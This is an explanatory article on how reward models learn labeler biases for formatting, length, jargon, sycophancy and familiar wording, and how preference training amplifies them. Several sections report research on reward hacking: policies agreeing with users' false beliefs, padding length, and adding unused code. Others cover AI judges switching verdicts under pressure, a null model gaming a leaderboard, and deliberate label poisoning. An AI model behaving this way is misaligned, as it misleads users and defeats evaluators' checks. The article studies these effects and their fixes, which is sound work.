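Rare but heavy losses strongly affect this average. Suppose bold text wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the asterisks break code. The bold answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds is −0.09, so answers with bold text get slightly lower scores on average. A reward model that could learn only one fixed bonus for bold text would fit the overall share of 54%, which gives a bonus of 0.16.

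### Which features do reward models favor?

Zhang and colleagues, who found a link between formatting and winning in Chatbot Arena votes, also tested models that judge answers. They collected answers to Arena prompts from several language models. For each feature, they made 200 counterfactual pairs by removing the feature from answers that had it. The table shows how often each model favored the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A model unaffected by the feature would score close to 50%.

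| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 34.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| Pairwise model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% | 72.0% |

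Five of the six strongly favored bold text, but they had little else in common. These percentages don't measure the size of the bonuses. A reward model that adds 0.01 for bold text and one that adds 2 would both favor it in every pair if nothing else affected the scores. Removing a list can also make an answer harder to follow, so some of the preference for lists may be reasonable.

FsfairX was trained on 700,000 response pairs in which Zhang and colleagues had counted the same features. Their counts let us calculate how often an answer with each feature was preferred.

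| Feature | Answers with the feature that labelers preferred | Test pairs in which FsfairX favored the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 58.2% | 68.5% |
| Bold | 58.0% | 95.5% |
| Links | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 44.5% | 15.0% |

The direction is the same for all six features, and the preferences are much more lopsided in the model than in the data. The derivation predicts this, because even a small bonus can decide a pair that is otherwise equal.

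Zephyr fits this explanation less well. Zhang and colleagues describe its preference for exclamation marks as consistent with its training data, but they found slightly fewer in preferred answers (22.5%) than in rejected ones (24.0%). Zephyr is a chat model without a separate reward model, so they calculated its reward from how much its training had changed the probability of each answer. Other effects of that training may therefore have influenced the result.

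### A few hundred one-sided labels

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately created a bias. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, added a small number of counterfactual pairs in which the answer with the feature always won, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
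| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any for their formatting, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. These were all the evidence about the feature, since only mixed pairs can create a reward gap and the researchers had removed the other mixed pairs. The added labels were also unanimous, so the loss would keep falling however large the gap became.

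The experiment shows that very few labels can determine how a reward model scores a rare feature, and a handful of labelers with the same habit could supply them. Human labels are rarely as one-sided as those in the experiment, though, and it doesn't show that 500 labels with a 60% lean would have the same effect.

The slight preference for bold text without any biased training pairs is just outside the range that chance would usually produce with 200 test pairs. If it is real, it may come from the language model the reward model was built from, which had already gone through preference training.

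The researchers next used their reward models to train policies. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-it wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. The researchers paired the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, then trained the policy on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). All four resulting policies used bold text and lists more often than the original model did. Adding bold-biased pairs to the reward model's data led to more bold text in the policy's answers.

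Even the reward model without added pairs increased both kinds of formatting. It had been almost neutral toward lists in the test, so the increase in lists probably had another cause. The formatted answers may have been longer or better in other ways.

Another experiment started from a model that used much less formatting. With ordinary DPO, this model wrote all its answers before training began. With iterative DPO, it wrote new answers after each round of 20,000 prompts. One round produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000 prompts, and later rounds produced more. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps generating new answers during training, also led to more formatting than ordinary DPO. The experiments used only models with 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models.

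### Do people favor the same features?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave people and reward models the same counterfactual pairs of answers, with 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (including flattery and excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. All four reward models were trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data.

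The reward models favored the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. A majority vote among three people exaggerates individual preferences, though. If each person independently chose the list 80% of the time, the majority would choose it in about 90% of pairs. The result is still some of the best evidence that people prefer lists when the substance is the same, and that reward models learn this preference from them.

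For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, and they favored both features much more often than people did. They also favored the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. The paper's example of a longer answer adds specific claims about exercise and stress hormones, so the answers in some of these pairs may have differed in information as well as length.

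Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. This figure overstates the reward models' errors because people often disagree with each other, as InstructGPT's contractors did on more than a quarter of comparisons. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. On average, having more of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' choice (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's choice (−0.12).

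Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to find out where these preferences came from. When only one answer was structured, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else differed between the answers, these rates would correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

The imbalance for lists matches what people chose in the counterfactual pairs, but the imbalance for jargon does not. Stronger models may use more technical terms in their answers, so labelers could choose those answers for their expertise while the reward model learns to prefer the vocabulary. In that case, the reward model would have learned a shortcut without any distortion in the labelers' judgment.

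Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the difference also arises because a feature becomes more salient when nothing else varies. Someone comparing two answers that differ only in jargon will probably notice the jargon and may object to it, but in an ordinary pair there is much else to notice. If so, people's reactions to counterfactual pairs are also an imperfect guide to how they choose between ordinary answers.

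### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 online workers chose between AI answers and then explained some of their choices. On four of each worker's 20 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Workers did not object in 91% of these 200 swaps. Their explanations described the substituted answer in 21% of the swaps and the answer they had originally chosen in 34.5%. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either answer.

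The result suggests that many people only weakly remember their choice or are only weakly attached to it. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong. The workers saw only one answer on the explanation page, and some may have forgotten the other or assumed that the website had made an error. Also, nobody swaps answers in ordinary labeling.

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public data after randomly flipping some of the 160,800 labels. The table shows how much less often the models agreed with the original labels on test pairs, and how closely their scores followed answer length.

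| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy barely changed at first because it counts only which answer gets the higher score, and random errors usually shrink a preference without reversing it. The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

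The growing influence of length has two likely explanations. If a share $s$ of labels flips at random, a true share $p$ becomes

$$p' = s + (1 - 2s)\,p$$

Suppose labelers choose the accurate answer 90% of the time when one answer contains an error, and the longer answer 60% of the time when the answers differ only in length. The reward gaps are 2.20 for accuracy and 0.405 for length. If 30% of the labels are flipped, the shares fall to 66% and 54%, and the gaps shrink to 0.66 and 0.16. The length gap is then 24% of the accuracy gap, up from 18%.

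Length is also easier to learn from noisy data because it varies in almost every pair. If raters prefer the longer response 54% of the time, that preference is clear over 10,000 pairs, where chance typically moves the observed share by half a percentage point. A particular kind of factual error might appear in only 25 pairs, where chance typically moves the share by nine or ten points. Even if raters preferred the response without the error in 66% of those pairs, the result would be hard to distinguish from an even split. The reward model could therefore learn that length matters but fail to learn about the error.

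When Wu flipped half of the labels, they no longer contained any information about what people preferred. The reward model's scores bunched together, which lowered the ordinary correlation between length and score, but the rank correlation was 0.39. The labels could not have taught the model this ordering, so it probably came from the network's design or earlier training. Training on noisy labels may therefore also produce a reward model with tendencies that labelers never had.

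It also mattered which labels were wrong. Flipping 30% of the labels changed the smaller reward model's ranking of 40% of test pairs when the flips were on the closest pairs, compared with 23% when they were on the clearest pairs. If salience also has the most influence when two answers are close, it will cause errors where they do the most harm. But salience pushes choices in a consistent direction, so an experiment with random flips can't measure the damage it would cause.

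### When the wrong answer looks better

The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model still chooses the right answer when the wrong one has the more elaborate style. It contains right and wrong answers to prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to produce three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups.

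| Group | Style of the right answer compared with the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Easy | More elaborate |
| Normal | The same |
| Hard | Less elaborate |

In one example, a reward model scored a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this 0.18 lead over the correct sentence means the longer, wrong answer should win 54% of the time.

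In 2024, a leading reward model chose the right answer in 46.6% of Hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. More recently, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the same Skywork collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. The right answers were the same in all three groups, so the 45-point difference between Easy and Hard comes from style.

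The best reward models now do far better. Wang and colleagues list a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series at 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports averages across the three groups of 92.8% for another model in the series, 91.5% for its own system and 83.9% for RM-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a judgment. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so training with that loss does not always produce a strong style bias.

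A reward model can score high on Hard even if it gives a bonus for style. Suppose it adds 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for markdown. It would choose the correct answer in every Hard comparison, but it would also favor markdown whenever two answers were equally good. Counterfactual pairs can detect this bonus because they test whether style affects the score at all, whereas RM-Bench tests whether correctness outweighs style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still reports biases in reward models close to the state of the art, including three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

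### When the labeler is an AI judge

AI judges now supply many of the labels, and they have their own biases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected 26 million response pairs for the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, too many for people to check individually. People carefully labeled a smaller set, using search engines and other tools. AI judges then labeled more pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. The last stage, which covered most of the data, involved no people. The researchers randomized the order of the answers and combined the verdicts of several AI judges. Combining verdicts reduces the influence of any one judge, but not of a preference that all the judges share.

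Older AI judges did share some preferences. On the counterfactual pairs Zhang and colleagues built, GPT-4 Turbo chose the answer with the feature at least 75% of the time for each of the six features, including emojis and links. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

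An AI judge's verdict can also depend on what else is in its prompt. Wu told 13 AI judges that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. The typical judge switched in 91% of cases.

The instructions may make a difference too. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave an overall verdict, the preferred answers were 36% longer on average. In UltraFeedback, where it scored answers separately for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness, the preferred ones were only 13% longer. The two datasets contain different answers, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

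A consistent AI judge can give a feature a much larger bonus than people would. GPT-4 Turbo favored bold text in 89.5% of counterfactual pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.14. That is about five times the gap for labelers who choose bold text 60% of the time. Current AI judges may have weaker preferences, but the same formula applies to their labels.

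## How does training on the reward model amplify the distortion?

Training a policy against a reward model can make a feature that labelers only modestly prefer appear in almost every answer. The size of the effect depends mainly on the size of the reward gap relative to the KL penalty. Experiments from 2023 found large increases in length and in the use of lists. Newer results on length are mixed, and some of the growth in length is unrelated to labelers.

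### From a small bonus to a habit

Let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a given prompt, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Writing $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ for the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give an answer, training tries to maximize

$$E_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\, E_\pi\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, multiply each of the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by a constant $Z$ so that the results sum to one:

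$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

With this definition, the objective equals $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Now suppose that answers with bold text get a bonus $g$, and that the rest of the reward varies in the same way among answers with and without it. The rest then cancels when we compare the two groups. If $p$ is the share of answers with bold text before training and $p'$ the share afterward,

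$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{g/\beta}$$

If labelers prefer bold text 60% to 40%, the reward gap is 0.405, and $e^{0.405}$ is 1.5. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers contain bold text, which gives odds of 0.43. With β = 1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 and rise to 0.64, so the share rises to about 39%. With β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the share rises to 96%. Even the 53% preference in the earlier example of a shared lean has a large effect when β is small.

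| β | Share with bold text if labelers prefer it 60% of the time | Share if labelers prefer it 53% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 59% |

In the first column, the share passes 60% once β falls below about 0.32. The policy then uses bold text more often than the labelers' preference for it would suggest.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy should match people's preferences, so that a 60–40 split among people becomes a 60–40 split among answers. Training with a KL penalty can miss this target even if the reward model is perfect, because the result also depends on how often the starting model gives each answer. In the example, a β of 1 would give 60% bold answers only if the starting model used bold text half the time. Without the penalty,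 the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, so a 51–49 split becomes 100–0.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. They trained a small Llama model with β = 0.02, at which a reward gap of 0.405 would multiply the odds by more than 600 million if training reached the optimum. But after 600 steps without an added length penalty, the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions were about where they had started. A small β therefore doesn't guarantee a large change in every trait.

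Several other things weaken the effect. If one answer in a thousand has bold text before training, the share rises to only 5% at β = 0.1. Bold text may also come with faults that the reward model penalizes, or it may lower the reward on some prompts, such as requests for code. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who derive the same factor for biased labels, add that the real change depends on the model's capacity and the training procedure.

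### What decides the direction?

In practice, the rest of the reward is rarely the same with and without a feature. Shapira and colleagues give a result for sycophancy that doesn't need this assumption. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy changes the frequency of agreement by

$$E_{\pi^*}[f] - E_{\pi_0}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(f,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

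The covariance is positive when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers, and training then makes agreement more common. If the covariance is negative, agreement becomes rarer. In the formula above, β is the strength of the penalty. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse, so a larger β in their paper means more pressure toward high rewards.

When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

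$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

where Δ is the average reward gap between answers with the behavior and answers without it. This is the mean-gap condition: under weak pressure, a behavior spreads if its average reward is higher. For the bold text example with β = 1, the approximation gives an increase of 8.5 points, close to the exact figure of 9.1. With β = 0.1 it gives 85 points, which is impossible from a starting share of 30%.

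Under strong optimization pressure, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose 30% of the policy's answers are bold at the start. Plain answers all score 0, while 95% of bold answers score −0.2 and 5% score 1. Bold answers score worse on average, and with β = 1 their share falls to 28%. With β = 0.1, their share rises to more than 99%, because the policy learns to write the rare bold answers that score 1.

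The proof also holds if $f$ marks answers with a list, an emoji or more than 300 words, rather than answers that agree with the user, so the same condition determines whether any of these features spreads. The experiments, however, tested only sycophancy.

In those experiments, a model wrote 128 answers to each prompt containing a false belief, half with instructions to agree with the user and half with instructions to correct them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-n sampling, agreement became more common as n grew on the prompts where it had scored higher, and less common on the others. The reward gap thus predicted the direction of the change, even though they had measured it on another model's answers. A feature can therefore spread on some kinds of prompt even if the reward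 model penalizes it on average.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the scores, so the effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to other score differences between answers. Suppose 30% of draws have bold text and the software picks the higher-scoring of two draws. If nothing else affected the score, even a tiny bonus would raise the share of bold answers to 51%. If the rest of the reward followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.405 would raise the share only to 35%.

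### Did answers get longer?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. In each dataset, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, but the trained models wrote much longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human comparisons | Upvotes on technical answers | Automatic |
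| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, the researchers sorted answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement came from moving to longer answers, and only 2% came from higher rewards within bands. The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length, but the share was still only 15% in a version of the training that kept lengths closer together.

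That version tripled the KL penalty, which cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula would suggest, but barely changed it on the other two datasets (from 257 tokens to 250, and from 94 to 97).

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The judges' preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain this result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text but won only 48% of the time, so training on length must have changed something else too.

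Lists spread in a similar way in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in a helpfulness dataset were lists, but after training the policy used lists in roughly half of its answers. The rounded 8% figures could hide a small labeler preference for lists. If the starting model also used lists 8% of the time and β were 0.1, a reward gap of 0.24 would be enough to raise that share to 50%. That gap corresponds to labelers choosing the list in 56% of pairs with one list, which would put lists in about 9% of preferred answers and 7% of rejected ones. Alternatively, labelers may have had no such preference, and the reward models may have learned one from some other pattern.

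The same study trained summarizers on two rewards. Training on a reward learned from human preferences doubled the length of the summaries, while training on a reward for factual consistency made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers. Both policies learned easy ways to score well, and writing longer text was only one of these.

More recent preference training often shortens answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares 12 training methods on two starting models, and training shortened answers in 20 of the 24 cases. On one of the models, ordinary DPO cut the average answer from 1,254 tokens to 921, while the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 10% to 39%. So better results don't require longer answers, though a very wordy starting model has more to cut.

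Answers can still keep getting longer during training when nothing limits their length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers grew without limit when the researchers removed a length penalty, but shrank to almost nothing under a simpler reward. For open-ended writing, *R2-Write* (2026) reports that answers got longer under baseline reinforcement learning but shorter when the reward also covered the reasoning process.

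The training algorithm can also favor longer answers, regardless of the labels. *Ring-Zero* (2026) attributes steady growth in a reasoning model's answers to a training loss that gives longer sequences more credit. Answers grew even for easy questions that the model had solved perfectly on its first attempt. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found a related imbalance in DPO: the loss was larger for pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, so those pairs had more influence on training. Longer answers after training are therefore weak evidence that labelers preferred length. By contrast, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median length fell during training with rewards from an automatic checker.

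A policy trained on programmed rewards can adopt a format almost completely. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing Python code rose from 35.1% to nearly 100% when researchers added a format reward to the reward for a right answer. The model did not work through the code step by step to get its answers, so much of the code played no part in producing them.

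### The pull of familiar text

People may also favor answers whose wording is familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it makes a trained model's answers more alike. The paper measures familiarity as the probability a language model assigns to the text before any preference training.

In 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, the more familiar answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. A difference of one standard deviation in familiarity raised its odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%, depending on the language model used to measure familiarity. The answers in a pair could still differ in clarity or detail, so some of this preference may be justified.

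In the paper's model, the reward is the answer's true usefulness plus $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$, where α is the weight on familiarity. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. Suppose a user asks for a US state, and the starting model names one state 60% of the time and another 40%. With α = 0.57, one of the paper's two estimates, the first state's share rises to 65% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1.

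This calculation works for a one-token answer but not for a long one. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent α is only 0.0057, and at β = 0.1 the exponent is 1.06 instead of 6.7. Sharpening should therefore be much milder for long answers than the published estimates seem to imply.

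Familiarity is almost the opposite of salience, because familiar text is easy to read and gives the reader little to notice. *Verbalized Sampling* explains the preference for familiar text by processing fluency (people tend to judge easy text as truer and better) and the mere-exposure effect (people come to like what they have seen often). In training, a bonus for bold text pushes the policy's answers toward one feature, whereas a bonus for familiarity strengthens whatever the starting model already tended to write.

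A reward model can have its own bias toward familiar styles. *One Bias After Another* warns that reward models respond to the style of particular model families, so a policy that already writes in the favored style may get inflated scores regardless of quality.

Other evidence suggests that labelers are not the only cause of the narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced a loss of variety to DPO. After training, 40% to 79% of questions in one benchmark produced answers that all meant the same thing. It also describes research that traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to a different cause, 3,053 stories in one model's training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than they should be, and that the training stage that reduces variety most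 differs between model families.

### Leaderboards as a second reward

Public leaderboards put similar pressure on developers. A company that tests several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score is doing best-of-n sampling with whole models instead of single answers. If the leaderboard's voters favor long or formatted answers, this selection favors models that produce them, even when the company's reward model has no such bias.

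Chatbot Arena's 2024 regression suggests that a model whose answers were always one standard deviation longer than its opponents' would gain roughly 43 points on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. This assumes that length itself wins votes, which the regression can't establish. Style control reduces the incentive to exploit features like length, but only for the features it includes.

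In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score from an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released publicly ranked much lower. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental version for human preference. Tuning for votes evidently raised the score, but the two versions may have differed in many ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from length, formatting or tone.

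Leaderboards with AI judges can be even easier to exploit. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a "null model" gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt and reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for length.

### When labelers judge answers that training has shaped

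Developers often repeat the process: the trained policy writes new answers, people label them, and the developers train again. In the method that Tsai and colleagues study, each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the exponential factor applies again. With a constant gap of 0.405 and β = 1, the share of answers with bold text would rise from 30% to 39%, 49%, 59% and 68% over four rounds. After ten rounds it would reach 96%, the same as after a single round with β = 0.1.

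The gap may not stay constant. If 96% of answers used bold text, only about 7% of random pairs would contain one bold answer and one plain one, compared with 42% at the start, so the new labels would contain much less evidence about bold text. Labelers who see bold text everywhere may also stop noticing it, and a plain answer might then stand out. Diminishing sensitivity should also weaken the pull of extra length as answers get longer. But the mere-exposure effect works in the other direction, since people could come to like a style because they see it often. Theory alone is not enough to predict whether the loop continues or stops.

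Experiments have measured parts of the loop. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes work in which repeated rounds of DPO improved quality but also made answers wordier. A trained reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment couldn't show how people's preferences would change.

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), people supplied new labels in each round, on 200 pairs of speech recordings. Listeners' preference for the model's speech peaked in the second round, at an Elo score of 1190, up from 1150 at the start. The researchers suggest that later pairs were less informative because the recordings had become more alike. This is some evidence that the effect of repeated training can level off, but it concerns speech and overall preference, not a surface feature of text. To test whether repeated training amplifies a preference for bold text, an experiment would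 need to record in every round how often the policy uses bold and how often labelers choose the bold response when only one of the two has it. If the policy kept using more bold while labelers chose it at the same rate, training would be compounding an old preference rather than responding to a change in what labelers prefer.

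## What reduces the distortion?

Correcting the reward model can sharply reduce its preference for length or formatting, but strong corrections can penalize useful detail or push the policy toward some other feature. Changing how people label responses addresses the problem closer to its cause, but the evidence for this approach is less direct, since much of it comes from AI judges or from tasks other than comparing chat answers.

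### Changes at the labeling stage

If both answers are about the same length, length can't stand out by contrast. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, matching lengths even loosely removed about half of the advantage of detailed answers. But a reward model learns how to score length only from pairs whose lengths differ. If every pair matches in length, any length bonus fits the labels equally well, and the model may keep whatever tendency it had before.

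Balancing lengths across a dataset may not be enough either. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on Skywork data in which the preferred texts were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). Its scores on RM-Bench still rose with length (correlation 0.53). A few very long rejected answers could explain the averages, and RM-Bench's longer answers do contain more information. Even so, the average lengths of preferred and rejected texts are a poor guide to what a reward model will learn.

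Software could also show every answer as plain text, so that bold type can't attract labelers' attention. The formatting would have to be removed from the training text too. Otherwise, if strong models happen to use bold, the reward model could still learn to favor it because their answers win. Labelers would also lose helpful lists and code blocks. Zilinskas and colleagues propose adding or removing formatting at random, which keeps these aids in some comparisons and also measures the effect of formatting. Suppose answers written with bold text win 58% of the time when the screen shows the bold and 52% when it doesn't. Their log-odds of winning fall from 0.32 to 0.08, so displaying the bold accounts for 0.24 of the reward gap, though part of that may be because bold makes the answers easier to read.

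Researchers have done some testing, mostly with AI judges, of scoring accuracy, completeness and style separately before making an overall choice. Writing about each answer first helped a weak judge with misleading pairs but barely helped a stronger one. Lawyers who scored single answers against criteria identified the intended better answer less often than lawyers who compared two answers. An overall impression can also affect every separate score, as when workers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported factual errors in answers whose only fault was that they were written for another prompt.

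A labeling task could include a question about a detail near the end of each answer, to check that labelers have read both. Planted errors have already worked as an attention check in the translation experiment with AI marks, and they could work in chat answers too. These checks would catch labelers who stop reading early, but not those who read everything and still give length too much weight.

Repeating some pairs with a different display could detect bias caused by the display, which repeats on an identical screen would miss. For example, a developer with 10,000 pairs could repeat 500 of them with the bold type removed. If 35% of the choices changed, chance alone would typically move the net result by about 2.6 percentage points, so the test would usually detect a real shift of seven points or more. Five hundred repeats are enough to measure bias across the workforce but far too few to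 judge individual labelers.

### New pairs and new weights

Developers can also change the training data after people have labeled it. Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained their reward models on counterfactual pairs in which the version with more jargon, padding or another unwanted feature always counted as worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The average difference between how often the models and people favored a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

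Adding counterfactual pairs that all penalize the same feature can easily overcorrect. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer contains bold text, and labelers chose the bold answer in 600 of them. If the reward model learns a single bonus for bold text, the best-fitting bonus is 0.405. Adding 200 counterfactual pairs that mark bold as worse removes the bonus, because bold now has 600 wins and 600 losses. Adding 500 gives bold 600 wins and 900 losses, which produces a penalty as large as the original bonus. If half of the added pairs favored bold and half didn't, the bonus would shrink without becoming a penalty, but it wouldn't disappear. With 1,000 such pairs, bold would still win 55% of the time and keep a bonus of 0.20.

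The right number of pairs depends on how much of the preference is unwanted. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, people favored structured answers about as often as the reward models did, so always marking lists as worse would teach the model something most people disagree with. A more careful design varies quality as well as length. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate counterfactual pairs meant to separate the quality of the content from its verbosity.

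Wang and colleagues reweight the existing training pairs rather than adding new ones. They first train a reward model, then sample many slight variations of its parameters. If the variations that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard. They calculate this relationship for every pair, solve for weights that should lower the error on Hard and raise it on Easy, and retrain the model.

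Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. RM-Bench defines the target, so a more independent check is RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general test, where the score fell by 1.4 points. A target that treated subjects separately raised accuracy on Hard by 10.2 points and lowered it on Easy by only 5.6, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

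One advantage of this method is that people can inspect the weights. The first version did badly on safety prompts that a model should answer, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the problem to a small class of training pairs. The weights also worked for smaller and larger models of the same family, and partly worked for a model from another family.

### Separating length from quality during training

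*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict the labels in the usual way. An extra term in the training loss pushes the two apart:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

Here $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the two scores, $\ell$ is the answer's length and ρ is the correlation within a training batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score has a correlation of 1 with length. The developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score alone.

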